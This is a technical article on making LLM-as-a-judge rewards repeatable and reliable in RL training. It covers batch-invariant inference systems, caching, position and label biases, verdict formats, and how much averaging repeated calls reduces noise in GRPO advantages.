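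LLM-42 lets users choose which requests must return identical outputs, and it barely slows the others. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, one of which needed identical outputs, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows every request in the batch, produced 415.

LLM-42 suits a judge that shares a server with other work. It is less attractive for a dedicated judge, where every call should be repeatable. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in nearly all their workloads even in that case. Two later comparisons got different results, partly because SGLang's mode has improved. Xin and colleagues found that mode 1.76 times as fast in a newer version of SGLang as in the version LLM-42 was built on.

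Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found in *CORUN* that mixture-of-experts models need more corrections. LLM-42 discarded 45% of the tokens that Qwen3-30B-A3B generated on its fast path, compared with 24% for Qwen3-32B, a similarly sized model without experts. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking by replaying only the tokens where the leading candidates are nearly tied. It needed far fewer replays than LLM-42 for the Llama models, but frequent ones for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A judge that answers with a single token avoids the problem, because other requests can't affect how LLM-42 computes the first token of a reply.

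Zhao and colleagues' CoRun avoids checking by fixing the batch shape in advance. The server reads each prompt alone, then generates text for up to 256 requests at once, filling any unused rows with padding. It doesn't split the attention sums during generation, and it ties the random numbers to the request rather than the row.

Padding adds little overhead when the server is busy and a lot when it is nearly empty. With one active request and more than 64 rows, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Training code tends to send grading calls in large groups, so CoRun would work well for most of a group and poorly for the last few calls. It is also a poor match for a judge that takes a short prompt and answers in one token, since the server would spend most of its time processing prompts one by one.

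BlockLock (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) processes several prompts together in a fixed layout. Its main version keeps the number of rows constant and pads each prompt to one of a few set widths, so a request never shifts when the other prompts change. In repeated runs where only the other prompts differed, 53% of pairs of replies were identical with ordinary padding, and all were identical with BlockLock.

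Qi and colleagues also found a source of variation unrelated to batching. On an NVIDIA H100, Qwen3-8B gave different replies to the same prompt at temperature zero, even when the server had no other requests. At the 280th token, one logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two candidate tokens. The variation stopped when they turned off cuDNN, the library their software used for attention by default. Thinking Machines Lab's finding that a GPU repeats the same work exactly therefore doesn't hold for every kernel. A team should first check that its judge returns identical outputs on an idle server.

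Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that the engine chooses between them and sets their parameters according to the batch. Their system, Detent, analyzes the code that makes these choices and finds the smallest set of values to hold constant. For Llama-3.1-70B on four GPUs, it needs to fix only three values for attention and three for adding up results across GPUs. An automatic tuner then takes 10 to 20 minutes to find the fastest constants for the expected workload.

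| System | What it fixes | Measured cost | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM's and SGLang's modes | One kernel per operation | 1.67 to 10.3 times standard latency per token | Slows every request |
| LLM-42 | Shape of the checking pass | Median latency 3% above standard when 2% of requests need it, but 3.9 to 5.1 times Detent's when all do | Expensive if every call must repeat |
| CoRun | Prompts read alone, constant number of rows | 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's mode | Slow with few requests |
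| BlockLock | Number and width of rows | 5% to 7% more time than standard vLLM | Tested only without experts, and timed mostly on batches of four |
| Detent | Values that select the kernels | 1.04 to 1.17 times standard latency per token | Needs retuning when the workload changes |

The first and last rows come from the same experiments by Xin and colleagues, so they are directly comparable. The highest figures for the engines' modes include runs in which requests arrived faster than the server could answer them, which inflates the delay. When each system ran at a load it could sustain, the two modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the cases Xin and colleagues checked. The BlockLock and CoRun figures come from other models, loads and hardware, so they can't show which system is fastest.

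Detent looks like the best fit for a judge that runs on several GPUs, partly because its guarantee covers cached prompt openings, which Qi and colleagues leave to future work. A group's grading prompts share an opening, and reusing it saves the server a lot of work. Detent's speed depends on tuning, though. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, long documents took up to 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for long documents.

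### What has to stay the same

Xin and colleagues describe a reply as the result of a function:

$$y = F(x, s;\ M, D, T;\ B)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the sampling seed, $M$ the model's code and weights, $D$ the deployment (the software build, GPU type and GPU count), $T$ the constants that Detent fixes, and $B$ the batch state, including the cache contents. Batch invariance guarantees that $y$ stays the same when $B$ changes, but not when any of the other variables change.

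To repeat a grade, a team needs the same weights, software versions, hardware, number format, sampling settings (including temperature), seed, and exact grading prompt. The number of GPUs is easy to overlook, but splitting the same model over more GPUs can change its replies. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch* and developed kernels to prevent it.

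Xin and colleagues tuned Detent separately for light and heavy loads. As long as the tuning constants stayed the same, its replies to the GSM8K problems did not depend on the load. But Detent added numbers in a different order under each set of constants, so switching sets could change the text. Retuning a judge in the middle of a training run, or updating its software, could therefore cause a little drift.

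A team that serves an open-weight judge itself can save the weights, freeze the software, reserve one type of GPU and regrade a few hundred stored outputs after any change.

With a hosted judge, the team controls only the prompt and whatever settings the provider exposes, while the provider chooses the chips, kernels and batches. Pinning a dated model version doesn't guarantee identical outputs. The GPT-4.1 judge in *Behind Aggregate Scores* was pinned and ran at temperature zero, yet more than a fifth of its outcomes changed on a rerun. A provider could offer batch-invariant serving, but customers can't add it themselves.

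### Storing each verdict

A team that uses a hosted judge can still get identical grades for repeated requests by saving every reply. The training code stores each full reply under a key made from the model version, the settings and the complete grading prompt, including the rollout. When a later request has the same key, the code reads the stored reply instead of calling the judge.

Caching the judge's outputs lets a crashed run resume from its saved rollouts with the same rewards. A developer can also change the rubric's weights or fix a bug in the parser, then recompute every reward without paying for new calls. Identical rollouts in one group also get the same reward. Without the cache, the judge might pass one and fail the other, and the update would then push the probability of the same text both up and down.

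Storing grades for reuse, like fixing the seed, doesn't make the first grade more accurate. It also doesn't help when a team repeats a training run from the beginning, because once the policy writes one different word, the grading prompt is new and the code has to call the judge again.

Stored replies can also hide noise from anyone trying to measure it, as may have happened in Ayyagari's experiment. Adding a call number to the cache key prevents this and lets a team average several separate replies.

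### Matching the trainer and repeating the grade

Most research on identical outputs in reinforcement learning is about the policy, not the judge. The serving engine generates rollouts with the policy, and the trainer then recomputes the probability of every token in them to work out the update. As vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) explains, the engine and the trainer use different kernels and batch shapes, so they round differently and get slightly different probabilities. The trainer therefore updates a slightly different policy from the one that generated the rollouts.

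This mismatch can make training fail. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for it, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab either reweighted the rollouts or made the two sets of probabilities identical. Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16. With standard kernels, its reward fell from 0.73 at step 299 to 0.44 at step 500, but it reached 0.84 with identical probabilities. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a smaller effect of the same kind over 100 steps with Qwen3 1.7B.

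None of this shows that an unrepeatable judge harms training. The judge isn't being updated, so its outputs don't have to match a trainer's. Thinking Machines Lab used rewards based on answers that a program could verify, so the collapse didn't involve a judge. A small rounding difference in the judge usually leaves the verdict unchanged, whereas the policy's mismatch between serving and training enters the calculation for nearly every token. Xin and colleagues found that a standard trainer matched the serving engine exactly on between 1% and 48% of tokens.

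LMSYS reports two training runs of Qwen3-8B with identical curves, after changes to both the serving engine and the trainer. If a judge supplies the rewards, it must be repeatable too for a team to repeat the entire run, since one changed verdict alters the update and then every later rollout. Repeating a run would help someone trace a sudden drop in reward to its cause. It wouldn't show whether a new rubric is better than an old one, because the two runs would diverge after the first different reward, and each would still be a single sample of what its rubric can produce.

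Repeatable grades probably do little to improve an individual update. GRPO compares rollouts that are almost always different texts, and the judge grades each one once. Suppose eight equally good rollouts are all borderline on one criterion. On an ordinary server, the judge might pass five of them today and four tomorrow. On a batch-invariant server, it would pass the same ones both days, but small differences in wording would still decide which ones pass, so the policy would still learn from differences that don't matter.

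This makes the slowdown hard to justify for every call in a run. LMSYS itself recommended SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. If grading took up a fifth of each training step, a mode that made grading take 2.3 times as long, about the slowdown Qi and colleagues measured for vLLM, would lengthen the step by 26%. Detent's slowdown of 1.17 times would add about 3%, which many teams would accept for easier debugging.

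### Identical grades that are wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) separately measured how often two judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, repeated their scores and how well they agreed with people. Both judges ran on local hardware. They scored 300 answers to 100 questions three times each, using the same rubric and a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers without seeing the judges' scores.

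| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation between runs (points) | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average difference from the human score (points) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average excess over the human score (points) | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| Correlation with the human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |

LLaMA gave the same score three times for all but eight of the 300 answers, but its scores differed from the human scores by almost 28 points on average. This error was a hundred times larger than its spread between runs, so even perfect repeatability would have barely reduced it. LLaMA was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate.

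Much of LLaMA's error was leniency, which may partly cancel within a GRPO group. The low correlation of 0.275 is more worrying for training, because it means the judge often ranked the answers differently from the human raters. Its scores account for only about 8% of the variance in the human scores. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, since the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967.

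The experiment is an extreme case because both judges are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which writes short and often poor replies. A stronger judge would probably agree with people more often, as Xie and colleagues' judge did on its mathematics rubrics, though most of that judge's errors also seemed to be consistent.

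The results also depended heavily on the subject. LLaMA's correlation with the human scores was 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics. A policy trained on its mathematics grades would get a repeatable reward that was almost unrelated to which answer was better. Qwen repeated its scores less often overall, but its correlation on the same mathematics answers was 0.51.

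## Order, wording and output format of the grading prompt

A judge's grades depend partly on details of the grading prompt that have nothing to do with the quality of the output, such as which of two answers comes first, how the rubric orders its criteria and what the possible verdicts are called. If the training code keeps these details the same on every call, they bias the grades, and repeating the call won't reveal the bias. If the details vary between calls, their effect shows up as run-to-run variance.

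### The order of two answers

Suppose a judge compares two equally good answers, X and Y, and picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. X scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it should average 0.5.

| How the judge sees the answers | Average score for X | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X always first, one call | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Random order, one call | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One call in each order, averaged | 0.50 | 0.32 |

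If answer X always comes first, the judge overrates it by 0.2 on average, and averaging a thousand calls would not remove the error. Random order removes the error on average but makes single grades vary more. Averaging one call in each order removes the bias and reduces the spread, but most of that reduction comes from making two calls, since two calls in random order would already lower the standard deviation to 0.35. The swap matters more for a strongly biased judge. If the judge always picked the first answer, X would get exactly 0.5 from every swapped pair, while the average of two calls in random order would still have a standard deviation of 0.35.

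In training, random order can be worse than a fixed order. Some reward graders, such as the one in *Step 3.5 Flash*, compare each rollout with a fixed reference answer. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) turns such verdicts into numbers from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better) and splits each number into two parts:

$$v_{\text{first}} = q + b \qquad\qquad v_{\text{second}} = -q + b$$

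The verdict is $v_{\text{first}}$ when the rollout comes first and $v_{\text{second}}$ when it comes second. The judge's preference for the rollout over the reference is $q$, and its preference for the first position is $b$. If the judge rates the rollout much better when it comes first (+2) and calls a tie when it comes second (0), then $q$ and $b$ are both 1.

If the rollout always comes first, every rollout in the group scores $q + 1$, and subtracting the group's mean removes the 1. If the order is random, some rollouts score $q + 1$ and others $q - 1$ (counting a preference for the rollout as positive), so two equally good rollouts can score two points apart. Even a fixed order doesn't cancel the bias completely, because the scale stops at +2 and a favourable position can push good and very good rollouts to the same verdict.

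The size of the position preference depends heavily on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had 21 judges compare MT-Bench answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Reasoning models and the largest models generally had smaller gaps, but the gaps for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were at least 0.05.

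In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 tasks (72%). GPT-4.1-mini's did so on 17 (59%), which could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini's result may partly reflect a preference for its own answers rather than for the first position. Yagubyan describes answer A both as the one shown first and as the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, but these can't both always be true, because the order was shuffled between calls.

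*BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite preference in the same model. Three judges compared summaries from SummEval in both orders. GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 329 comparisons, choosing whichever summary came second on 273 of them and whichever came first on only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on 908, choosing the second on 794 and the first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on only 142 and had a weak position preference. A judge's position bias may change with the task or the prompt, so a team can't rely on a published figure to correct for it.

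Haiku's preference for the second answer would not have shown up as variance in Ayyagari's main experiment. The reference answer always came first, so the preference would have favoured every candidate without causing any flips.

Ayyagari swapped the order of the answers in the 80-prompt pilot. With either Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same candidate won overall in every run, whichever came first, and Haiku's pair disagreement was almost identical in the two orders. This fits Gemini's tiny gap in *Reliability without Validity*, but it doesn't rule out a position effect. One candidate was a smaller version of the other, and a clear difference in quality could outweigh a preference for one position. Individual verdicts may also have changed without changing the overall winner.

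The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if both calls agree and recording a tie if they don't. A tie seems fair for most pairs where the calls disagree. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, which has a reference verdict for each pair. The judges matched the reference on 60% to 69% of pairs when swapping the answers left their choice unchanged, and on 47% to 51%, about chance, when it changed their choice.

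A tie can discard useful information, though. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original machine-learning study design with a version containing a planted flaw, and often chose correctly in only one of the two orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so the order had apparently affected whether it noticed a real problem. A rubric criterion that names the likely flaw would probably recover more of these cases than a tie rule.

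### Score options and criteria

The order of answers can't affect a judge that scores one output at a time, but its prompt still lists the possible scores in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat this list as a multiple-choice question. They gave six open models a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5, and used ten orderings that put every score in every position twice. With these orderings, a judge that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time.

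On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option in the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. gpt-oss-20b favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while gpt-oss-120b was close to even. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 made no difference to the bias. Telling the judge to ignore the order hardly reduced it, and replacing the list with prose made it about 20% worse. The most effective prompt change was adding two worked examples, one from each end of the scale, which reduced the bias by about a third.

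The bias probably affects yes-or-no criteria too. When Xu and colleagues cut the scale from five options to two, the bias became stronger for five of the six judges.

Averaging over different orderings works better than changing the prompt. At temperature zero, averaging over ten balanced orderings improved agreement with human ratings. Grading ten times in one fixed order gave 8% of that improvement, while three balanced orderings gave 70% and five gave 87%. Randomly chosen orderings did about as well as balanced ones, so training code only needs to shuffle the list. The improvement was clear mainly for strongly biased judges. The correlation with human ratings rose by 0.08 for gpt-oss-20b on SummEval but didn't rise for Qwen3.5-9B on a set of short stories.

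With four candidate responses per prompt, the highest-scoring response under the balanced orderings also differed from the one under the fixed order on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes are probably broken ties, because repeated grades in one order are mostly the same whole number and several candidates can share the highest score. That would explain why gpt-oss-120b's winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even though it had almost no position bias.

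The order of the criteria matters when one call scores several of them. Xu and colleagues rotated four criteria for summaries and six for stories, each scored from 1 to 5, and found that a criterion's position affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The typical gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points. The largest was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries. If scores were rescaled to between 0 and 1, that gap would be a fifth of the criterion's weight. On stories, the same judge's engagement score was 0.52 points above its average for that criterion when the criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth.

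There is much less evidence on the rubrics that most training runs use, which have yes-or-no criteria written for each prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, comparing one call for the whole rubric with one call per criterion. The small judge Qwen2.5-3B passed more criteria at every position with the single call, and the increase was much larger early or midway through the rubric than near the end. The changes were small for gpt-oss-20b. The experiment did not shuffle the criteria, so it can't fully separate the effect of position from the effect of the kind of criterion that tends to come early. Nobody appears to have shuffled such a rubric during training and measured the effect on the policy.

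Grading the whole rubric in one call also reduced agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight settings, and made groups in which every rollout received the same reward more common in all eight. It led to the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons, though many of the differences were within the variation between training runs.

As with reference answers, if the judge gets the rubric criteria in the same order for every rollout in a group, much of the position effect is shared and cancels. Shuffling separately for each rollout turns that effect into noise between rollouts. A sensible compromise is shuffling once per group, so that no criterion always has the favourable position. A team that can make several calls per rollout could use the same few orderings for the whole group and average the scores.

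### Several outputs in one prompt

Teams can save money by putting many outputs into one prompt and asking for a list of verdicts. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether a verdict then depends on the other outputs in the prompt. They had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters grade the same 2,000 items per task in random sets of 25, always choosing the most likely token. They then shuffled the items into new sets and had the models grade them again.

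The new sets changed 11% to 22% of pass-or-fail decisions on harmful comments and students' short answers. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8.4%, and rounding on the server changed at most 2.1%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions when the sets changed. On the much easier task of predicting whether a restaurant review was positive, only 3% to 4% of decisions changed.

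One student wrote that an organism's "optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which matched the reference answer. Qwen3-4B marked it correct when grading it alone and in one set of 25, but only partly correct in two other sets. It gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.85 every time, so a reward based on these probabilities would not have shown that the item was borderline.

Both the other items' text and the verdicts the judge had already written contributed to the changes in verdicts. Grading one set in nine different orders and taking the majority still left 52% to 60% of the changes between sets, because the same 24 items remained in the prompt. Taking the majority over fifteen different random sets also averages out the effect of the other items, but the result still differed from the verdict on the item alone for 8% to 18% of items. Grading items together shifted those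 verdicts consistently, which more votes can't correct.

These numbers may not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where a shared prompt would probably contain several rollouts answering the same question. Comparing rollouts directly might help the judge see small differences between them. But each rollout's reward would then depend on its place in the list and on the other rollouts, and both effects would vary within the group, so subtracting the group mean wouldn't remove them. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt and caching the shared instructions, which recovers most of the savings.

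### Wording and labels

Yagubyan also tested a second prompt that asked for the same comparison in different words. Two judges each graded ten tasks, 20 times per task with each prompt. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in five of the 20 combinations of judge and task, and the flip rate on a task rose or fell by an average of 13 percentage points. Some of the five changes could be chance, since a judge that is evenly split on a task would change its majority between two sets of 20 calls about half the time even with the same prompt. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the phrasing.

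Judges can be sensitive to harmless rewording and still miss changes in meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the rubric criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, so a correct judge should have reversed its verdicts. Only 16.8% of verdicts changed for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some of them may have been poor, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. A failure this large would still be serious in training, because a judge whose verdicts depend little on the criterion is mostly rewarding something else.

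The labels for the verdicts can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) had a model judge from part of a worked arithmetic solution whether the final answer would be correct. They set the required reliability in advance, and the judge never reached it. In the original design, the judge answered A or B, and its probabilities for the two letters gave a score for each of four candidate solutions. Swapping which letter meant "correct" tended to reverse the ranking of the four. The median rank correlation between the two versions was −0.63, against a required 0.90.

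A preference for the letter A that was the same for every solution would raise or lower all four scores together and leave their ranking unchanged. The observed bias differed between correct and incorrect solutions, and one assignment of the letters separated them much more than the other did. The bias would therefore not cancel within a GRPO group.

To correct for this, Zhu and Zhang asked each question twice, once with each assignment, and averaged the two scores on the log-odds scale:

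$$z_{\text{sym}} = \frac{z^{(+)} + z^{(-)}}{2}$$

Here $z^{(+)}$ and $z^{(-)}$ are the judge's log-odds that the solution is correct under the two assignments. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, and half their difference, 0.4, measures the bias. The calculation is the same as for swapping two answers. Averaging removes the main effect of the letters but not every interaction between the letters and the content.

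The correction wasn't enough to make the rankings stable. In a repeat measurement, the median rank correlation was only 0.40, even though the scores typically moved by less than 0.01. In about 84% of tasks the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so their scores were nearly identical and tiny changes reordered them.

### The format of the verdict

A judge's conclusion can also depend on the kind of verdict the prompt requests. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These replies are compatible if "similar" means 4 or higher, but as rewards the rating would be worth 0.5 and the "No" would be worth 0.

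Feldhus and colleagues looked for the cause inside five open models. They traced which internal connections affected the verdict on five tasks, each posed as both a rating and a classification. The two formats shared a set of components in the middle and later layers, and separate components near the output turned the result into a rating or a label. In Gemma 3 12B, for instance, three of the 17 attention heads they analyzed served both formats, nine served only ratings and five served only labels. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the judgment.

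They conclude that the model makes one underlying assessment and that the inconsistency comes from converting it into the requested format. This seems plausible, but the method recovered almost nothing for Gemma 3 12B on two of the five tasks, and all five models are small by current standards. The method also doesn't show which format is more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies with two judges, comparing True-or-False verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Training with ratings produced the better policy in ten of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The main advantage of ratings was fewer ties, so the policy could learn from more groups. Ratings also agreed more often between repeated calls in seven of eight settings, although agreement on a 0-to-10 scale isn't directly comparable with agreement on two verdicts.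 Ratings were not more accurate, and with gpt-oss-20b their accuracy against a panel of stronger models was lower in all four settings.

The same experiments varied whether the judge explained its verdict and whether the explanation came before or after it. Verdicts were most repeatable when the judge gave no explanation. Putting the explanation after the verdict produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest gains for the 3-billion-parameter judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can mislead itself by writing a poor critique first. A stronger judge may benefit more from reasoning before it decides. Most of the differences with gpt-oss-20b were tiny.

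Asking for a complete ranking makes small changes much easier to see. In a later design, Zhu and Zhang had a judge rank ten candidates in one reply, then resent 100 requests unchanged the next day. The whole ranking matched in 78 cases, the top candidate matched in 95, and 98.6% of the individual pairs kept their order. Most mismatches were swaps between neighbours. A reward based on each candidate's rank would therefore often change slightly, while a reward for the top candidate alone would change rarely but by a lot.

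### Unreadable verdicts

The judge also has to follow the format reliably. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* tested 37 models on four verdict formats. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in double brackets or included a JSON object somewhere in the reply. Few models consistently returned JSON with no surrounding text, and requests to put the verdict at the end had mixed results. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets, so the parser had to tolerate small errors.

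The server enforces the fixed schema that resolved the 24% parse failures in Ayyagari's pilot by only letting the judge write tokens that fit the required structure. In the main experiment, at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable for every judge. The judge still wrote its explanation before the verdict. A schema can't by itself stop a judge from repeating itself in the explanation until it runs out of tokens, so Ayyagari suspects that the constraint also made such loops less likely.

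The remaining failures need a handling rule, and assigning them a reward of zero is a bad one. In a group of eight equally good rollouts, a single zero gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65, the largest penalty possible for a group of that size. With a 24% failure rate and one call per rollout, 89% of groups would contain at least one failure if failures were independent.

The code should retry instead, as *GIM* (2026) does by repeating each failed judge call up to three times. If the server returns identical outputs for identical requests, the retry needs a different seed or a higher token limit, or it will fail the same way. If every retry fails, the safest choice is to exclude the rollout from the group and compute the mean and standard deviation from the others. Zhu and Zhang follow a similar rule in their audit, treating a measurement with a missing label as invalid and never filling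 in a value. If the result for only one criterion is unreadable, the code can drop that criterion for every rollout in the group, so all the rewards still cover the same criteria.

The exception is a grade that is missing because the rollout is empty or far too long. The policy caused that failure, so a low reward is appropriate. Excluding such rollouts would let the policy avoid penalties by producing text that the judge can't grade. A rising failure rate during training is therefore worth investigating even when each failure is handled correctly. Ayyagari's code stopped an evaluation if more than 1% of a rerun's verdicts were unreadable, and a training run could use a similar alarm.

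## Averaging repeated calls to one judge

A team can reduce its judge's run-to-run variance by grading each rollout several times and averaging the grades. Averaging four independent calls cuts the variance to a quarter. How much this helps training depends on how much the rollouts in a group really differ. Averaging does not remove errors that the judge repeats on every call.

### The noise share of an update

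Suppose the true quality of the rollouts for one prompt has variance $Q$, and the judge adds independent errors with variance $E$. The rewards then have a variance of $Q + E$. Because group-relative advantages are just rescaled rewards, the part of their variance that comes from the judge's noise is

$$\text{noise share} = \frac{E}{Q + E}$$

Take a standard deviation of 0.05 for true quality and 0.07 for the judge, about what the earlier ten-criterion rubric with two evenly split criteria produces. The variances are 0.0025 and 0.0049, so noise makes up 0.0049/0.0074, or 66%, of the advantages' variance. Averaging four calls lowers the judge's variance to 0.0012 and the noise share to 33%. (The noise share is one minus the intraclass correlation, measured within a single group.)

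Noise also shrinks the part of an advantage that reflects quality, because GRPO divides by the observed standard deviation, which noise inflates. That part falls to about √(1 − noise share) of its noise-free size, which in the example is 58% with one call and 82% with four.

In some cases the update goes the wrong way and makes a better-than-average rollout less likely. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often a rollout that is one standard deviation from its group's mean gets an advantage with the correct sign:

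$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{Q/E}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $G$ is the group size. The $1 - 1/G$ appears because each rollout's own error also shifts the group mean. With eight rollouts and the numbers above, the sign is correct 78% of the time with one call and 94% with four. The sign is correct less often for rollouts closer to the mean, with figures of 65% and 78% at half a standard deviation.

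The noise share grows as the rollouts become more alike, because $Q$ shrinks and $E$ does not. This table keeps the judge's standard deviation at 0.07:

| Standard deviation of true quality | One call | Four calls | Sixteen calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 92% | 75% | 43% |

Each time the true spread halves, a team needs four times as many calls to keep the noise share constant, so a number of calls that works early in training may be too small later.

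GRPO doesn't give less weight to groups with little real variation. Xie and colleagues prove that the squared advantages in a group average 1 after normalization, whatever the raw spread. A group whose rewards differ by 0.003 therefore has as much weight in the policy update as one whose rewards differ by 0.3, unless the rewards are identical or so close that the small constant in the denominator matters.

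To limit the damage from judge errors, Xie and colleagues normalize the reward for a correct final answer separately from the rubric reward. The errors then can't change the part of the advantage that depends on the answer. The benefit was small. This method averaged 72.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 72.1% for a version that merged the two rewards. When rollouts differ only because of judge errors, the separately normalized rubric reward still carries its full weight.

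A judge that gives nearly every rollout the same score creates a similar problem. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a constant judge score adds no information about which rollouts in a group are better. The paper's reward also depends on whether a program runs the policy's plan successfully, so that result then determines which rollouts are favored. If the judge's score were the only reward, normalization would scale any remaining noise up to full-size advantages. The paper instead uses a reward model trained to tell good solutions from deliberately damaged versions of them, which should increase the useful variance between rollouts.

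### Judge noise in the gradient

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, separate judge noise from other noise in the gradient itself. They train two models in turn, one that writes rubrics and a judge that uses them to choose between two answers. The rubric writer earns 1 if the judge picks the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise. The variance of its gradient estimate from one sampled rubric $r$ is

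$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(r)(1 - p(r))\,\|u(r)\|^2\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(p(r)\,u(r)\right)$$

where $p(r)$ is the probability that the judge chooses correctly with rubric $r$, and $u(r)$ is the change in the rubric writer's parameters that would make $r$ more likely. The left-hand term is the judge's noise, since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of one pass-or-fail verdict. It would disappear if the judge always gave the same verdict for a given rubric. The right-hand term comes from sampling different rubrics and would remain even with a perfectly repeatable judge.

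When Xu, Liu and colleagues train the judge on a frozen rubric, only a $p(1-p)$-type term remains. They conclude that the rubric writer's updates are noisier and that training should start with the judge. This assumes that the rubric writer's gradients are not much smaller than the judge's, which they argue is a mild assumption.

Their analysis is about training a reward model, but the same algebra applies to a policy if $r$ is a rollout and $p(r)$ is its chance of passing a criterion. Averaging $k$ calls divides the left-hand term by $k$ and leaves the right-hand term unchanged. After enough calls, nearly all the remaining variance comes from which rollouts the policy produced, so more grading barely reduces it.

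### What averaging leaves behind

The summed error of $k$ independent calls, each with error variance $E$, has variance $kE$. Dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, so the average has variance $E/k$. Its standard deviation falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$, so four calls halve it and sixteen quarter it.

Averaging repeated calls works only if the calls are independent, so each call needs its own seed and a new reply instead of a cached one. At temperature zero, averaging removes little variance except what rounding on the server causes.

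Averaging more calls doesn't reduce a judge's bias. GRPO subtracts the part of the bias that all rollouts in a group share, but the part that differs between rollouts acts like noise that never averages out. Suppose this part has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is unrelated to the rollouts' quality. In the earlier example, bias and run-to-run noise together would then cause 75% of the advantages' variance with one call, 60% with four, and 50% even with unlimited calls.

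Zheng and colleagues had three judges score 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people on a scale from 1 to 10, at temperature zero. Each judge scored every plan five times unchanged and once in each of 55 rewordings, which kept the facts the same but changed, for example, the order in which the travelers were discussed. For the medium- and high-quality plans with eight travelers, the variance was 0.42 across unchanged repeats and 1.10 across rewordings. The 1.10 includes repeat noise because each judge scored each rewording only once. Averaging four calls per rewording would reduce only that noise, lowering the variance to about 0.79.

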